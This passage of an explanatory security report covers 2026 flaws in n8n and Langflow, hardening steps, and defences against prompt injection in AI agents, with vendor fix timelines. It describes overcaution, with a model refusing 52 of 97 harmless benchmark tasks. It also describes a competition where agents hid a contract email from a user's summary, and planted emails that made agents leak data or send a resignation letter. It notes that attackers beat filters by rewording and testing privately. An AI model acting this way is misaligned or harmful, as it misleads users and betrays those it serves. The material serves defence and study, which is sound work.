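Severity scores can also differ for flaws that are almost equally dangerous. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) rates that flaw 9.9, while the July advisory rates the arrow-function flaw 8.8. Both flaws let someone who can edit workflows run commands on the server. The ratings differ only on whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component. It clearly can in a workflow builder, which stores credentials for many other systems.

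A severity score can leave out a lot about a vulnerability, as with CVE-2026-27493, Pillar's other finding of February 2026. n8n's form pages are public by design, and some repeat what the visitor typed, for example to thank a supplier by name. n8n could process such a page twice, and on the second pass it treated the visitor's text as an expression. Combined with a sandbox escape, this let a stranger run commands on the server.

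Cohen says the risk applies to any multi-step form that displays user input, and counts more than 50,000 potentially vulnerable forms on the internet. According to n8n, whose account GCVE (2026) reproduces, such a form is vulnerable only if its designer also began the field that displays the input with a particular character, which serves no purpose there and would produce a visibly odd result. n8n considers such a field very unlikely to persist.

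Pillar counted forms that anyone can reach, but Cohen doesn't report how many have the necessary configuration. n8n has an interest in playing the flaw down, but the condition it gives is specific enough for an administrator to check. The same GCVE page lists scores of 9.5 and 9.0, along with an April estimate of about a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

Flaws that require an account to exploit still need patching. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* shows that CISA added this n8n flaw, which requires an editor's login, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 11 March 2026. The entry also links to a report by the internet company Akamai on Zerobot, malware that targets n8n. The attackers may have used stolen or weak passwords. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that federal agencies had two weeks to install a patch that had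 been available since December.

### Langflow and the first 20 hours

Langflow's most serious documented flaw of 2026, CVE-2026-33017, was in an endpoint (an address at which software accepts requests) that lets visitors run public workflows without logging in. The endpoint should have run only the workflow that the owner had published, but it accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor and ran any Python code inside it without a sandbox.

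MITRE's *CVE-2026-33017* lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version and distinguishes the flaw from CVE-2025-3248, an earlier one that also let outsiders run code. Langflow fixed the earlier flaw, which affected a different endpoint, by requiring a login there. Requiring a login for public workflows would have defeated their purpose. The earlier fix also did not add a sandbox, so code submitted through any other unguarded endpoint could still run with Langflow's full access.

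*CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the attacks that Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, recorded on its honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable servers that log what intruders do. Langflow published its advisory on 17 March at 20:05 UTC, and the first attack came at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time and concludes that the attackers worked from the advisory.

Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks on decoy servers from six internet addresses. Four sent identical automated probes, probably from one operator. Others looked through the server's files, tried to install more software and copied the settings where Langflow installations commonly keep passwords and keys. Because the targets were decoys, the recordings show how fast the attackers moved and what they were after, but not how many companies lost data.

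CISA's listing is separate evidence of exploitation. GCVE's copy of the entry shows that CISA added it on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to update. An agency that updated on the last day would have been exposed for three weeks after the first recorded attack, so the deadline is a poor target for a company whose Langflow server is reachable from the internet.

Attackers are still looking for such products. *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that hackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Node-RED, another flow builder, and trying to install tools to control the server.

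### An operating procedure

The measures below assume that someone will find another escape. They aim to keep strangers from reaching the builder and to limit what an escape exposes.

#### Separate execution

These settings apply to self-hosted n8n.

| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE` | `vm` from 2.35.0 and 1.123.73; `legacy` in earlier versions | `vm` |
| `N8N_EXPRESSION_ENGINE_FRONTEND` | `legacy` | `quickjs`, available from 2.41.0 |
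| `N8N_RUNNERS_MODE` | `internal` | `external`, with a separate runner container |
| `N8N_RUNNERS_ENABLED` | Needed only on 1.x, where task runners are off without it | `true` on 1.x |

Large installations spread work across several servers called workers. Each worker needs its own runner container, and every n8n process needs the same expression settings. If an administrator misses one worker, the workflows that run there are less isolated.

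The runner container should have its own limits. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an unprivileged account, a read-only file system and an image without a command shell. It also recommends blocking access to the system files that let code read a process's settings, which may include secrets. The company should keep n8n's encryption key out of the runner container.

n8n writes a warning to its log at startup if the server uses the legacy engine, and current versions also warn about internal mode. An administrator should look for these warnings after each restart, but a configuration can mislead. In a forum post, *Internal "JS Task Runner" spawns despite N8N_RUNNERS_MODE=external in v2.0.3*, a user reported that an internal runner still started and took the work. To check, the administrator can stop the runner container in a test installation and run a workflow with a Code node. If the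 code still runs, it is running somewhere else.

A company that can't yet enable task runners can confine n8n's file access to one dedicated folder, as Mondoo's *GHSA-j4p8-h8mh-rh8q* recommends, though this is weaker protection. By default, n8n blocks access to its own home folder but not to the rest of the file system.

#### Few editors and separate installations

n8n's advisories repeatedly recommend that only fully trusted users create or edit workflows, and warn that this does not remove the risk. The administrator should list every account with that right and ask whether its holder could be trusted with every credential in the installation. An escape would give the holder exactly that.

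If the answer is no, the company can run more than one installation. The purchasing team's n8n then holds only purchasing credentials, so an escape there doesn't expose payroll credentials. Separate installations cost more to maintain, but they still limit the damage if the next sandbox fails. Each credential should also have as few rights as possible. For example, the supplier workflow needs permission to add suppliers, but not to read or change existing bank details.

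Imported templates should go through the same review as code. The reviewer has to open each node and read its expressions, because a field that seems to contain only a formula can contain a malicious expression.

#### No public exposure

Sysdig recommends placing Langflow behind a firewall or a proxy that requires a login. A proxy is a server that receives requests first and passes on only the permitted ones. Langflow's own login would not have protected against CVE-2026-33017, because the vulnerable endpoint was designed to work without it.

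The supplier workflow needs a public form, so its n8n server can't be closed to the internet. The proxy can pass requests for that form and block all others, including those for the editor. Staff can then reach the editor and the rest of the server through the company network. This would not have stopped attacks on CVE-2026-27493, which could be exploited through the form itself. If the company doesn't use n8n's forms, the administrator can disable the form nodes.

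The server's outgoing traffic should also be limited to the services its workflows use. This makes stolen credentials harder to send out, although an attacker may still misuse a permitted service.

#### Fast updates

Sysdig puts the median time to install a patch at about 20 days, compared with 20 hours for the first attack on Langflow. Sysdig, which sells a product that detects intrusions as they happen, concludes that such detection becomes the main defence. Detection is useful, but blocking public access would have stopped every attack Sysdig recorded and costs much less.

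Administrators should therefore update an exposed builder the same day a critical advisory appears, or cut off outside access until they can. Someone also has to follow the vendor's own advisories. n8n disclosed the arrow-function flaw on 22 July, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72765* (2026) dates the CVE entry to 11 August, so a team that tracked only CVE numbers would have learned of it 20 days late.

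Some companies may prefer to leave this work to n8n by using its hosted service, n8n Cloud. They get patches faster but depend on n8n to isolate them from other customers. Pillar's first escape also worked on n8n Cloud, where Cohen could see internal services that customers share. Cohen warns that an attacker might have reached other customers' data but doesn't report reaching any himself, and some of n8n's other barriers held.

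#### Credentials after a compromise

Updating the software fixes the flaw, but an attacker can still use any credentials they have already copied. If someone may have run code on the server, the company should disconnect it and rebuild it from a clean, updated version before changing the credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who still controls the server would steal the new ones too.

The administrator then has to revoke each credential at the service that issued it and create a new one. Changing only n8n's encryption key is not enough, because the attacker may already have decrypted the old credentials, which still work outside n8n. The administrator should also replace model providers' keys, because an attacker may be able to use them to read stored conversations and run up charges.

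Workflows also need checking before they are restored from a backup. Cohen points out that an attacker could change the address where n8n sends its language model requests. The workflow would still produce normal answers, but every prompt would pass through the attacker's server, along with any new keys.

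## Choosing between filters, human approval and restrictive designs

Separate containers and servers limit what hostile code can reach, but a planted instruction can still make an agent misuse the tools it is allowed to call. Filters are meant to catch the instruction before the model reads it. With approval prompts, a person has to confirm an action before it happens. Restrictive designs use ordinary software to block actions that untrusted text has influenced.

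| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Nothing about any single email, though fewer attacks get through | Little to install, but false alarms block legitimate text | An attacker rewords the text until it passes |
| Human approval | Someone consents before each marked action | Staff time and delay | The person approves without checking, or the prompt leaves out what matters |
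| Restrictive design | Untrusted text cannot trigger the actions that the rules cover | Some legitimate tasks become impossible, and someone has to label the data | The labels are wrong, or the harm comes through something the rules don't cover |

### Filters

A filter is usually a classifier, a model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. In the supplier example, software would pass each retrieved email to the classifier before adding it to Copilot's context. The classifier returns a score, and the software removes or flags any email that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also removes or flags more emails from honest suppliers.

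Microsoft offers developers Prompt Shields, a classifier that detects cross-prompt injection. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Developers have to program how their application responds when Prompt Shields detects an attack. Security staff can see the alerts in Microsoft's Defender portal and compare them with other events.

Microsoft gives no detection rate in its account of these defences and describes guaranteed detection as an open research problem. The emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak got past Microsoft's injection defences.

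Microsoft also uses Spotlighting, which marks outside text instead of blocking it. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it. It then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Like any instruction to a model, this one makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they fail.

#### What a 99% detection rate means

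Suppose a filter stops 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 200. If the result for each email is independent of the others, the chance that the filter stops all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%, which leaves about an 87% chance that at least one gets through. A filter that stops 99.9% would still leave about an 18% chance. The chance of a successful attack may be lower, because the model might ignore an email that gets through.

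The results are unlikely to be independent. If the attacker sends 200 nearly identical emails, the classifier will probably treat them alike, so the real risk is lower than 87%. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next email, which raises the risk. Any developer can use Prompt Shields, so an attacker may also be able to test wording in private and send only the version that passes. And a vendor may have measured the 99% on old attacks, which is weak evidence of how well the filter catches new ones.

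Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed, though by less than the simple calculation, which assumes independent attempts, predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases after ten attempts and about 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

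Anthropic has also published results with and without its added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. Buyers should therefore ask for figures from a setting like the one they plan to use, and ask how many attempts were made.

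#### Tests with attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to the defence. Their software used the result of each attack to write a better one, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most.

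Four of the defences were filters. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider emailing a company normally could not. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting but not Microsoft's classifier. Fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.

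Many successful attack texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models resist indirect prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that collected 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

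That low rate doesn't hold against a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) describes a test at Google DeepMind in which 16 AI agents worked on each attack, sharing notes and copying each other's best attempts. They had up to 320 tries to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the model resisted every try.

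| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1% |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% each |

The attacker's ability made a large difference. With 150 tries, attacking agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Gemini 4 Argon, but those running on Gemini 4 Argon broke it in 13% of scenarios. An unchanged model may therefore pass a test this year and fail it next year, when attackers will have better models.

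Google's filters and other outside defences were off in these tests, so the figures are for the models alone. The unwanted tool calls were harmless, and a model might refuse a harmful one more often. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, attackers succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used different scenarios and a different attacking model, so it doesn't show how much the defences helped.

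#### What false alarms cost

A filter can also disrupt legitimate work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on tasks that contained planted attacks. The model completed about 61% of the tasks without a filter and 32% with one. A filter that removes a whole document also removes the facts the user needed from it.

In the supplier example, a filter might remove an email that contains a bid. Before turning the filter on, the administrator can run it over a month of ordinary supplier mail and count how many messages it would have removed. The assistant should also tell the user when the filter has removed something, since a summary that leaves out a bid may look complete.

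### Human approval

Microsoft relies on the user's consent when it cannot sufficiently detect or limit a harmful action by other means. For that consent to protect anyone, the prompt has to show enough for the person to recognise a wrong action:

- For an email, the prompt should show the full address, the complete text and any attachments.
- For a change to a record, it should show the old and new values.
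- For any action, it should name the outside material the agent had read and state whether anyone can undo the action.

Software should take these details from the tool call itself, because planted text can also influence a description the model writes. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary. The user could in principle have found this in the log of tool calls, but such logs are usually too long and complex for people to check effectively.

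OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar problem in the agent built into its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In a demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. An approval prompt showing the recipient and the letter would probably have helped, but one without those details might not have, because the user was expecting an email.

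OpenAI advises users to check both the action an agent proposes and the information it would share. It also advises against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review the inbox and do whatever is needed, because they give planted text more room to influence the agent. Narrow requests also help the person approving actions, because if a manager asked only for a summary, a proposed change to a supplier's address is clearly out of place.

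#### Habitual clicking

A person who sees many harmless prompts may start approving them without reading them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers may also trick people into approving. They don't measure either risk, so a company can't use the paper to estimate how often its staff would approve a bad request.

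A company can measure how carefully people review approval requests by recording how long they take to decide and how often they refuse. It can also occasionally insert a harmless but clearly wrong request, such as an email to a test address it controls, and count how many people approve it. If most do, adding more approval prompts will not help, and the company will need fixed rules instead.

#### Agents that work in the background

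Human approval is harder when an agent starts without a user's request. In a chat, a user can compare the proposed action with what they asked for. When an incoming email about a supplier starts the agent, the approver has no request of their own to compare the action with, and may know nothing about the supplier.

Delays also make human approval less reliable. If 30 requests build up overnight, the manager may approve them all at once to get the work moving and miss a bad one. The system should show high-risk requests separately, treat unanswered requests as refused, and send each request to someone who knows the records involved, such as the person who maintains supplier accounts.

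Another option is to have the agent save its work as drafts, so that an employee can review a finished set of order updates once instead of answering a prompt at every step. This works only if saving a draft has no outside effect. In ReLeak, Microsoft's servers followed a link in a file that Copilot had merely saved.

### Restrictive designs

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before a tool runs. Microsoft researchers used it in FIDES, an experimental system for controlling agents. FIDES tracks whether data is trusted and who may read it, as follows:

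1. When a tool reads data, software labels it. A supplier's email is untrusted. An internal price list is trusted, but only the purchasing team may read it.
2. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels. A result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.
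3. The model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because the software can't reliably tell which sentence influenced the output.
4. Before a tool runs, the software checks the labels against the company's policy. An action with serious consequences may require that no untrusted text influenced the call. Sending data may require that every recipient is allowed to read it.
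5. If the call breaks the policy, the software refuses it, however convincing the model found the planted text.

On their own, these rules would make many agents useless. Once the model had read one supplier's email, all its output would be untrusted, and it could no longer take any action that required trusted input. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in named variables. The main model sees only a variable's name, but it can pass the contents to a tool or to a second, quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools.

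#### One malicious email, step by step

Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise this week's supplier emails and send the summary to a colleague in finance. One email contains an instruction to send a competitor's prices to an outside address. The company has labelled supplier mail as readable by purchasing and finance.

The agent calls the mail tool. The text of the emails is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in variables and passes only the variable names to the main model. The main model then calls the quarantined model to summarize the emails. The attacker's instruction is part of the quarantined model's input and may affect its output, but that model can't look up prices or send anything. Its summary goes into another variable, which is also untrusted.

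The main model then calls the email tool to send that variable to the colleague. The manager chose to send the email and supplied the address, and the colleague is allowed to read supplier mail. The policy can therefore allow the email even though its text is untrusted.

If the main model opens the emails itself, its context becomes untrusted. If it then follows the attacker's instruction and tries to send the prices out, the software blocks the call because untrusted text influenced it and the outsider isn't allowed to read the prices. The software doesn't have to detect the attack. But the same policy would now also block the manager's legitimate email to finance, because the software can't determine which of the two calls the attacker caused.

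Some tasks require the agent to act on what an email contains, such as booking a meeting if a supplier asks for one. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An attacker may still be able to change the answer, but a single yes or no can't contain a new instruction. The company has to decide whether a wrong answer would be acceptable.

#### How CaMeL differs

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also uses a quarantined model, but its main model plans the whole task before the agent reads any outside data. It writes the plan as a short program based on the user's request. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a custom interpreter runs this program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the policy before each tool call.

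If the manager asks only for a summary, the program contains no step that sends prices to an outsider, and a supplier's email can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside data can still decide which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program pays an invoice when the email contains a certain phrase, a supplier can cause the payment by including that phrase.

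#### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested both designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also includes about three dozen attacker goals, which researchers combine with the harmless tasks. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test.

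| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and the variables recovered some of the lost work in every environment except travel. The injection counts exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored after checking them by hand. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the stronger model o1, up from 41%.

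The zero depends partly on how the researchers labeled the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If it labels a customer's comment as trusted, the policy check will let an attack in that comment through.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL results for two models. With o4-mini, 1 of 963 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the environment. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded. The agent completed about half the tasks in three environments but only 1.4% in travel, so a company can't assume the agent will be as useful with a different model.

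CaMeL also blocked the attacks in later tests, but it failed to complete many tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw is a competing design, and adapting CaMeL to the test may have affected its performance. In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's results depended heavily on its policy. When it ran on the model MiMo-v2.5 with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer tasks.

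The AgentDojo benchmark has faults. *Indirect Prompt Injections* shows that some of its planted texts replace the information an agent needs, so no agent could complete the task. AgentDojo also counted an agent as hijacked when it had only quoted a hotel review. In a version adapted for several agents, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test.

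Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without additional security policies, which could reduce the share further. Someone also had to document the format of every tool's results, because the main model writes its program before seeing any of them.

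Running costs depend on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent used. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the main model at every step. The ratio may differ for an agent that mostly reads mail, so the company should measure it before comparing prices.

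#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the tool calls that the policy restricts. A planted email can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, which the agent may then send to a colleague without breaking any rule. Information-flow control alone would not have stopped hidden text from making Copilot in Word change the figures in a report.

The policy may also not cover displaying the answer. FIDES normally checks only tool calls and treats answers to the user as harmless, although its design allows checks on answers too. If the chat window loads external images, as Copilot's did in EchoLeak, displaying an answer can send data out. The company then has to treat displaying an answer like sending an email, or block the images.

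FIDES doesn't stop every indirect leak either. An attacker who can see which tools an agent calls, or in what order, may infer something about the private data. This reveals much less than an email full of records, but it could matter if the secret is a single fact, such as whether a company plans to accept a bid.

Users sometimes ask for what these designs try to prevent. For example, one AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In the *LLMbda Calculus* reruns with policy checks off, CaMeL wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and an attack succeeded twice. CaMeL's guarantee excludes tasks of this kind, and a company should not allow them on any agent that can make payments.

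The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user. An instruction planted in that text made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outside address.

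They fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on the data. After that, no attack in their tests succeeded, but the change lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. A ServiceNow customer with teams of agents should ask for the same separation, because second-order injection also depends on one agent acting on text that another has read.

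Finally, the software that checks the labels has to work. If code can escape its sandbox and call a service directly, as in ChatMate, the call may never go through the policy check.

### Whether injection can be solved

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, so he recommends that designers concentrate on limits outside the model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" the attack. OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams, but argues that continuous work can reduce the risk. It trains a model to find new attacks, then trains its agents to resist them and improves the safeguards around those agents.

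Microsoft argues for layers because each one makes an attack harder, and limits on the damage still apply when detection fails. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that a better model isn't enough and recommend several layers of defence. The vendors and the NCSC therefore agree that some attacks will get through, but they disagree about how much to rely on making the model more resistant.

The Google DeepMind test is good evidence that models can become more resistant, which matters for a mailbox that receives mostly crude attacks. But a model that fails in a third of scenarios against a determined attacker should not be the only protection for a company's payments.

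The benefit of layering defenses also depends on whether the layers fail independently. If they do, and each of three layers stops 90% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. But a filter and a model may both accept the same polite, plausible request, so adding another filter may help little. A rule that email can go only to a stored address fails for different reasons, such as a programming error or a wrong address, and a more persuasive email doesn't change the rule. A company that already has one filter therefore gains more by adding such a rule than by adding a second filter.

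FIDES and CaMeL are consistent with David C.'s claim. Their quarantined models can still follow planted instructions but have no tools to carry them out. Prompt injection remains unsolved in the sense that nobody can guarantee a model will never follow an attacker's text. But for a narrow set of actions, a company can already prevent that text from causing the harm the company most wants to avoid.

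### Choosing by the harm a wrong action would do

A reviewer can choose a defence for each action by assuming that a planted instruction has passed the filter and that the model is following it. The worst harm the action could then cause determines the minimum protection. Most agents need protections from more than one row of this table.

| Worst result of a wrong action | Minimum protection | Example |
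|---|---|---|
| The user reads a misleading answer and can check it | A filter, links to the original material and no outside images | Summarising supplier mail |
| A message or record is wrong, but someone can correct it | Fixed limits on the fields, records and recipients the tool accepts | Sending an order update |
| Confidential data leaves the company | A fixed rule on who may receive the data, with a person approving any exception | Emailing a price list |
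| Money leaves, someone gains access rights, or nobody can undo the harm | Untrusted text cannot trigger the action, and a person confirms it through a separate channel | Changing a supplier's bank details |

David C suggests a rule for setting these limits, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have only the privileges that person would have. For example, an agent reading a supplier's email may record a question or a bid, since the supplier may submit either, but while that email is in its context it should not be able to read a competitor's prices or approve a payment, which the supplier may not do.

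A company doesn't need FIDES or CaMeL to apply this rule. The service-request agent described earlier already follows much of it. If a product can't enforce the protection an action needs, the company should leave the tool for that action disconnected.

For example, an agent may notice that a supplier's email asks for a change of bank details and open a task for the accounts team. The agent should not fill in the new account number or supply a phone number from the email. An employee should call the supplier on the number already on file and enter the details by hand.

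## Judging a vendor's fix and looking for earlier misuse

Even a company that tightly limits its agents depends on vendors to repair the underlying products. When a vendor announces a fix, the company has to judge whether the fix will last and whether anyone exploited the flaw before then. The announcement usually includes little information about either.

### How a flaw in a cloud service becomes public

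A researcher first reports the flaw privately. The vendor then changes its own servers and publishes a short advisory. The researcher publishes a full account afterward, sometimes months later. Microsoft published its SearchLeak advisory on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Taler explained the attack. For ShareLeak, the gap was almost three months.

Repairing a flaw before disclosing it protects customers. When a self-hosted product such as Langflow has a flaw, attackers can read the advisory and exploit the flaw before customers install the update. With a cloud service, the vendor has normally made the repair before publishing the advisory. Researchers often wait for the repair too. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim Security held back its account of EchoLeak until Microsoft had finished the repair.

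The disadvantage is that customers have little to check. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the SearchLeak advisory, describes the flaw in one sentence as command injection, in which software passes on outside input that another component treats as a command. It mentions neither Enterprise Search nor Bing. Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory also classifies the flaw it covers as command injection. Both advisories state that Microsoft has fully mitigated the problem and issued the CVE for transparency.

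An n8n administrator can check whether a fix is in place by comparing version numbers. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official ShareLeak record, gives no version number. Customers also can't learn from it which component Microsoft changed, when the flaw first appeared, or whether their own data leaked.

三村 (2026) reports in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* that on 17 September 2026 Microsoft announced fixes for 18 flaws in Azure, Copilot and other cloud services. Seven had the maximum score of 10.0, and none required customers to do anything. A security team that reads only advisories requiring action would have skipped all 18. It should also read no-action advisories for products that handle its sensitive data, and note the fix date, because any search for earlier misuse ends there.

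### How long repairs took

The table lists documented cases by repair time, shortest first. It gives a range when the only public date is the month of the report or a period covering several reports.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher | 23 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 7 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 |
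| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 |
| ShareLeak | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 |
| Copilot Cowork network bypass | 24 June 2026 | By 19 August 2026 | At most 56 |
| ReLeak, generated file | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak, image | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
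| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | At most 135 |
| Copirate 365 | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |

Most of these dates come from the researchers who found the flaws. Varonis supplied both dates for CoSnitch, and Microsoft's advisory is dated the same day as the fix. Varonis also supplied the report date for Reprompt, and Windows Central (2026) gives the date by which Microsoft had patched it. Faisal gives a separate fix date for each ReLeak flaw but only one period for the three reports.

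Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that EchoLeak took five months to fix, which he considered very long for such a flaw. It took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found related problems in May. Copirate 365 later took about as long and CoSnitch took much longer, but Microsoft already knew about this kind of attack by then, so novelty can't explain those delays.

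Microsoft may have partly fixed CoSnitch before August. The German site famesystems reports a partial fix in February 2026, and Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, calls the August fix the "final fix". Microsoft's advisory mentions only the August fix. If the February report is right, the flaw stayed partly open for six more months without public notice.

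#### Why these cases give no average

Published cases are not a random sample, because security firms choose which findings to publish and have reason to prefer dramatic ones in well-known products. Quick repairs of minor flaws may never become public. Also missing are reports that a vendor is still working on and those it declined to act on, which have no fix date. An average of the table would therefore be a poor guide to how fast Microsoft or Salesforce usually fixes flaws.

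The counts also start when the flaw was reported, although it existed before then. They are still useful for planning because they show that a vendor and a researcher can know about a serious flaw in a widely used assistant for months without customers knowing. From 29 July to 18 August 2026, for example, Microsoft had reports of both CoSnitch and at least one ReLeak flaw, and neither was public.

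### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium on that scale. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high.

The two scores differ only on whether the victim has to do something. Microsoft recorded that the victim does, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) shows that the 7.5 assumes no action by the victim. Both scores assume that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, with little difficulty and without an account, and that the harm is a serious loss of confidentiality.

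For a flaw like this one, CVSS adds an impact score to an exploitability score, then rounds up to one decimal place. The impact score is 3.595 whether or not the victim must act. The exploitability score includes a factor of 0.85 if the victim need not act and 0.62 if the victim must, which makes it 3.887 or 2.835. The totals are 7.482 and 6.430, which round up to 7.5 and 6.5.

Microsoft's lower score fits the attack better because the victim had to click a link. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives the same reason for the score. But the link led to a real Microsoft domain, so the click was a weaker obstacle than the score suggests.

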